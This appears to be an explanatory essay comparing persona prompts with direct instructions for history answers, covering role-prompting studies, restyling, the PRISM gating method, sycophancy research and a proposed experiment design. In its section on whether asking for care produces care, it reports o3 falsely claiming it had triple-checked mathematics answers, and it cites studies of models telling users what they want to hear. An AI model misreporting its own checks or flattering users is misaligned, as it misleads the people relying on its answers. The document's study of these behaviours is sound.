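No study has separated the effect of telling a model it belongs to a subreddit from the effect of giving it the subreddit's standards, but experiments on other personas suggest that explicit standards change behaviour more dependably. In the coding study by Salomon and colleagues, one biography described a startup engineer called Ron and mentioned that his code tends to run short. With this biography, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 30% less text and GPT-5.5 wrote 25% less. The remark works much like an instruction, and both models followed it. The librarian biography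 had no such remark, and only Opus changed its behaviour much in response.

Adding a role can also make models worse at following explicit constraints. Ji and colleagues found the largest losses in constraints on the content of an answer rather than its outer format. Most of r/AskHistorians' rules for answers concern content.

*PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), a project that rewrites chat data in different voices, had similar trouble with style. In 200 conversations whose system prompts set a checkable limit, such as at most three sentences, replies stayed within the limit 86% of the time without an added style, but only 58% of the time with a style description placed below the limit. Putting the limit last, as an explicit override, raised the figure only to 66%.

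Some evidence favours keeping the role. In *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), prompts with a role beat plain prompts on several tests. Removing the word "expert", or replacing it with "top" or "amateur", mostly lowered performance. A forum's name may also convey habits that its written rules leave out, such as giving sources without being asked. But a user can name the forum without assigning a role, by asking for an answer that would meet r/AskHistorians' standards.

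### The r/AskHistorians prompt as plain instructions

The table rewrites a persona prompt line by line. The quoted rules come from the sidebar of r/AskHistorians.

| Persona prompt | Direct instruction | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| You are a regular contributor to r/AskHistorians. | Write for an interested reader with no training in history. | The model has no biography to elaborate |
| "Write Original, In-Depth and Comprehensive Answers, Using Good Historical Practices." | Answer the question first, then give the evidence for and against. | The prompt asks for evidence instead of length |
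| "Provide Primary and Secondary Sources If Asked." | Cite a source only if you can identify the author, work and passage. Otherwise, say that you have no source for the claim. | A missing reference becomes acceptable |
| "No Tertiary Sources Like Wikipedia." | If you can search the web, open each page before you cite it. | The model has something specific to do |
| Do not speculate. | Mark your own inferences as inferences. | Useful guesses stay, with a label |
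| (Members who don't know stay silent.) | If you don't know, say so. If nobody knows, say that instead. | The model has an alternative to guessing |

The last line distinguishes between two reasons why, according to The Outline, a popular question may go unanswered on the forum. Either the experts don't know the answer or no member specialises in the subject. A reader of the forum can't always tell which reason applies, but a model can at least try to indicate it.

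The prompt should omit the forum's rules about asking questions, such as "Nothing Less Than 20 Years Old" and the rule that questions should be clear and specific. A model given the first rule might refuse to answer a good question about 2015.

Under the direct instructions, a model might answer the question about Roman soldiers and salt like this (the example is constructed):

> No surviving source describes soldiers receiving salt as wages. Pliny the Elder (*Natural History* 31.89) connects the word *salarium* with salt, and I infer that the story grew out of that connection. Nobody knows how the word came to mean an allowance.

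This has most of the content of the r/AskHistorians version without the forum's voice, and it labels the one guess. The instruction about sources is the weak point, because a model that invents references can't reliably identify the invented ones. In Naboulsi's test, a similar instruction made models cite less often, which is encouraging, but nobody has compared this set of instructions with the persona.

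### Answering first and restyling afterwards

A user who wants the forum's voice as well can ask for a plain answer and then have the model rewrite it in that voice. Doan and colleagues compared this method with writing in the style from the start, using 604 conversations and a set of response styles, such as compact expert prose or the relaxed manner of a knowledgeable friend. Another model judged whether each reply was recognisably in the chosen style and whether its content matched that of a reference reply.

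| Method | In the style | Same content as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| New reply, no style requested | 35.1% | 44.6% |
| New reply written in the style | 75.7% | 37.6% |
| Existing reply restyled | 67.1% | 96.9% |

Writing in a style is much less destructive than the gap between 96.9% and 37.6% suggests. Each reply was compared with a single earlier reply, which the model had written with no response style. When the model tried again under the same conditions, its new reply matched the first only 44.6% of the time, so writing in the style lowered agreement by about seven points. The restyled replies had the advantage of starting from the existing text.

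Because success here means "same content", a restyled answer that repeats an error still counts as a success. Restyling helps accuracy by letting the user check the facts before the persona is added. The rewrite should then leave those facts unchanged, which also means it can't correct any errors that remain.

A second run used 1,000 conversations from existing datasets. Restyled replies kept the original content 93.0% of the time and were in the style 57.5% of the time. For new replies written in the style, the figures were 25.4% and 79.5%. However, the system kept the original reply on 35% of turns because the rewrite had lost some protected text.

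Those unchanged replies make restyling look safer and less effective than it was. If all of them counted as having the same content, about 89% of the changed replies did too. If the unchanged replies fitted the style as rarely as the originals did (17.4%), about 79% of the changed ones fitted it, nearly the same share as for replies written in the style from the start. Both estimates are rough, partly because the researchers measured content only on the first reply of each conversation.

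Restyling may need a capable model, because in the study by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, answering first and then revising in role generally helped only the largest models.

Doan and colleagues told their model to keep every fact and number the answer needed when restyling it, and never to invent sources to suit a style. For a forum voice, it makes sense to also tell the model to keep every hedge and not to invent any experience for the speaker. A rewrite that changed "nobody knows" to "historians think" would read more smoothly but lose the most important part of the answer about *salarium*.

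### Using a persona only where it helps

Expert personas improved some kinds of writing and lowered scores on the MMLU exam in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. The same paper proposes PRISM, a training method that keeps a persona's effects for the requests where they help. It has five stages:

1. The model writes requests that would suit each of 12 personas.
2. It answers each request with the matching persona and without it.
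3. It compares the two answers twice, with the order swapped. The persona wins only if the model prefers its answer both times.
4. The researchers train a gate, a small classifier that predicts from a request whether the persona would win.
5. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to reproduce the winning answers without the persona in the prompt.

When a request *x* arrives, the gate calculates

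*R*(*x*) = σ(*W* · *h*(*x*)),

where *h*(*x*) is the model's internal activity after its first layer, *W* is a set of learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. At 0.5 or above, the adapter switches on. Below that, the original model answers unchanged.

The table shows average scores out of 10 on the paper's 80 open-ended tasks.

| Model | No persona | Matched expert in the prompt | PRISM |
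|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 | 7.53 | 7.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 | 7.16 | 8.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 | 7.46 | 7.76 |

These gains are modest, since the reported uncertainty for a single category of task is often 0.3 to 0.5 points. The effect on knowledge is clearer, because all three models kept their original MMLU scores under PRISM, whereas training Qwen without the gate lowered its score from 71.7% to 67.4%. Qwen's gate switched the adapter on for only about 6% of MMLU questions, compared with 73% to 78% of safety tests. PRISM can also miss the benefits of a persona. An expert persona in the prompt raised Llama's average refusal rate on harmful requests from 52.9% to 62.0%, but PRISM left it at 52.9%.

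On two models trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the gate sent 97.6% and 99.4% of requests to the original model, so PRISM did almost nothing. The researchers tested no model larger than about 8 billion parameters.

PRISM's gate learns from the model's own preferences rather than from correct answers, which is a weakness for factual questions because training could favour the persona when its answer is impressive but false. On MMLU, PRISM protected accuracy mainly by leaving the persona off.

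Someone using an ordinary chatbot can't train a gate, but can apply the same idea by hand, using a persona for drafts or criticism but not for factual questions. Choosing a better persona is not enough. Xiao and colleagues improved how their system matched roles to questions, but the roles still made answers deeper and less clear.

### Whether asking for care produces care

Some experienced users doubt that direct instructions work either. They accept that a system prompt can change tone and format, but in their experience, a model told to double-check everything or to put probabilities on its claims appears more careful without being so. One user tested OpenAI's o3 on mathematics with a long prompt that demanded triple verification. The answers didn't improve, and the model added false claims about how thoroughly it had checked them.

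Another user, who had recently added a system prompt, asked Claude for the biblical story of Balaam. The response followed the story with a caveat that the talking donkey was hard to believe, but included no such caveat about the angel or the curses. These are anecdotes, and other users replied that better wording would prevent such mistakes. The worry is still reasonable, and it applies at least as strongly to persona prompts, because they explicitly instruct the model to play a part.

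Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, partly supports the sceptics. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reports that an explicit instruction against sycophancy made Llama agree with users more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected and became more likely to disagree.

Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, found that phrasing a matter as a question reduced sycophancy more than a direct instruction did. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters and turned each into statements with the same content, such as "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied, and two judge models scored the replies for flattery, excessive agreement and similar faults. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher on the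 judges' scale. Sycophancy also increased when the user expressed more certainty.

The researchers then tried three remedies on the statements. The estimates below come from their statistical model. Lower values mean less sycophancy, and zero has no special meaning.

| Treatment of the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Instruction to reply without being sycophantic | 0.51 |
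| The model rephrases it as a question, then answers | 0.16 |
| A separate model rephrases it, and the first sees only the question | −0.55 |

The plain instruction helped here, with nearly two-thirds of the reduction achieved by having the same model rephrase the statement, so the sceptics are too pessimistic if they think such instructions never work. Rephrasing worked better, probably because it removes the sign of what the user wants to hear instead of asking the model to resist it.

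In a plain-language summary of the paper, the UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers tell the model in the system prompt to rephrase the user's input as a question before responding. The Institute also notes that the study used single exchanges on subjects without a factually correct answer. Applying the result to history questions is therefore an inference, though a plausible one.

By that inference, someone who has heard the story about salt should ask "Were Roman soldiers paid in salt?" rather than assert that they were. Asking "Why were Roman soldiers paid in salt?" would still take the claim for granted. *SWAYed by False Premises* found sycophancy in response to this kind of built-in assumption in all six models it tested.

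Instructions seem to work best when they name an action, as Diep found when telling models to be honest about being an AI. In the rewritten r/AskHistorians prompt, "mark your own inferences" will therefore probably work better than "be rigorous".

### The missing experiment

An experiment could settle much of this by independently varying the community's name, the claim of membership and the written rules. *Handle with CARE* came close to doing this, but its prompts changed several things at once.

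| Part | Absent | Present |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The prompt mentions "an online history forum" | The prompt mentions "r/AskHistorians" |
| Membership | "Answer this question from the forum" | "Answer this question as a member of the forum" |
| Rules | No rules | The forum's rules, with its name removed |

Testing every combination takes eight prompts. Two more would be useful, one that doesn't mention a forum and one with the direct instructions. Each model should answer the same questions under every prompt, with the same settings and, at least at first, without web search. The rules make a prompt longer, so a further test should replace them with unrelated text of the same length. That text should be chosen carefully, since the librarian biography affected Opus.

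The questions should cover well-documented facts, popular myths and unresolved matters. They should be hard enough that the model gets only about 70% right without a persona, so that accuracy has room to improve.

Each answer needs four scores:

- **Correctness:** whether its main claim agrees with a key that historians prepared in advance.
- **Citation support:** whether each source exists and says what the answer attributes to it.
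- **Abstention:** whether the model declined to answer, counted separately for questions with and without a known answer.
- **Confidence:** the percentage the model gives when asked in a separate message afterwards, compared with how often it is right.

The people or models checking correctness should see a plain list of the answer's claims, so that a scholarly tone can't sway them. Researchers should report accuracy both for all questions and for those the model answered. Otherwise, a prompt that makes the model skip hard questions will seem to have made it more knowledgeable.

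The experiment would have to be large. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), a study of model decisions, gives a standard formula for the smallest difference that a comparison can reliably detect. Rearranged, it gives the number of answers needed in each condition:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the accuracy and *d* the difference to detect. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a change of 3 points from about 70%, this gives

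*n* = 7.84 × 0.42 / 0.0009 ≈ 3,660,

or roughly 3,700 independent answers per condition. With only 20 answers per condition, the study that gives the formula could reliably detect only differences of more than 40 points.

Asking the same questions in both conditions reduces the number, because some questions are easy or hard under any prompt. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, only questions that one condition gets right and the other gets wrong show which is better. The formula then uses *q*, the share of such questions:

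*n* = 7.84 × *q* / *d*²

| Questions on which the conditions differ | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 870 |
| 20% | about 1,740 |
| 42% | about 3,660 |

Pairing doesn't help in the last row, where the answers differ on 42% of questions, as two unrelated sets would if each were 70% right. In the first row, a 3-point gain would mean that about 57 of the 870 questions went from wrong to right and about 30 from right to wrong. Smaller tests can easily miss effects of this size. In the video study, comparisons on 200 questions could reliably detect only differences of 8 to 10 points, but reported gains in that field are typically 1 to 5 points.

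Asking each question several times also helps, but less than adding new questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which question difficulty is evenly spread. In that example, four answers per question halve the variance of a model's score, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Miller also warns against treating related questions as independent. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, doing so made the margin of error look about a third of its true size. The same problem would arise with ten questions about Roman army pay, or ten claims in a single answer.

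With 1,740 questions and eight prompts, each model would write 13,920 answers. Every answer would count towards all three comparisons, because half of the prompts include the name, half the membership and half the rules. Detecting whether membership changes the effect of the rules by 3 points would take about four times as many answers as detecting an average effect of 3 points.

If the rules raised accuracy and telling the model it was a member added nothing, a user could drop the role. If naming the forum raised accuracy without the rules, the model would have learned something useful about the forum that the rules don't state, and the user should keep the name.
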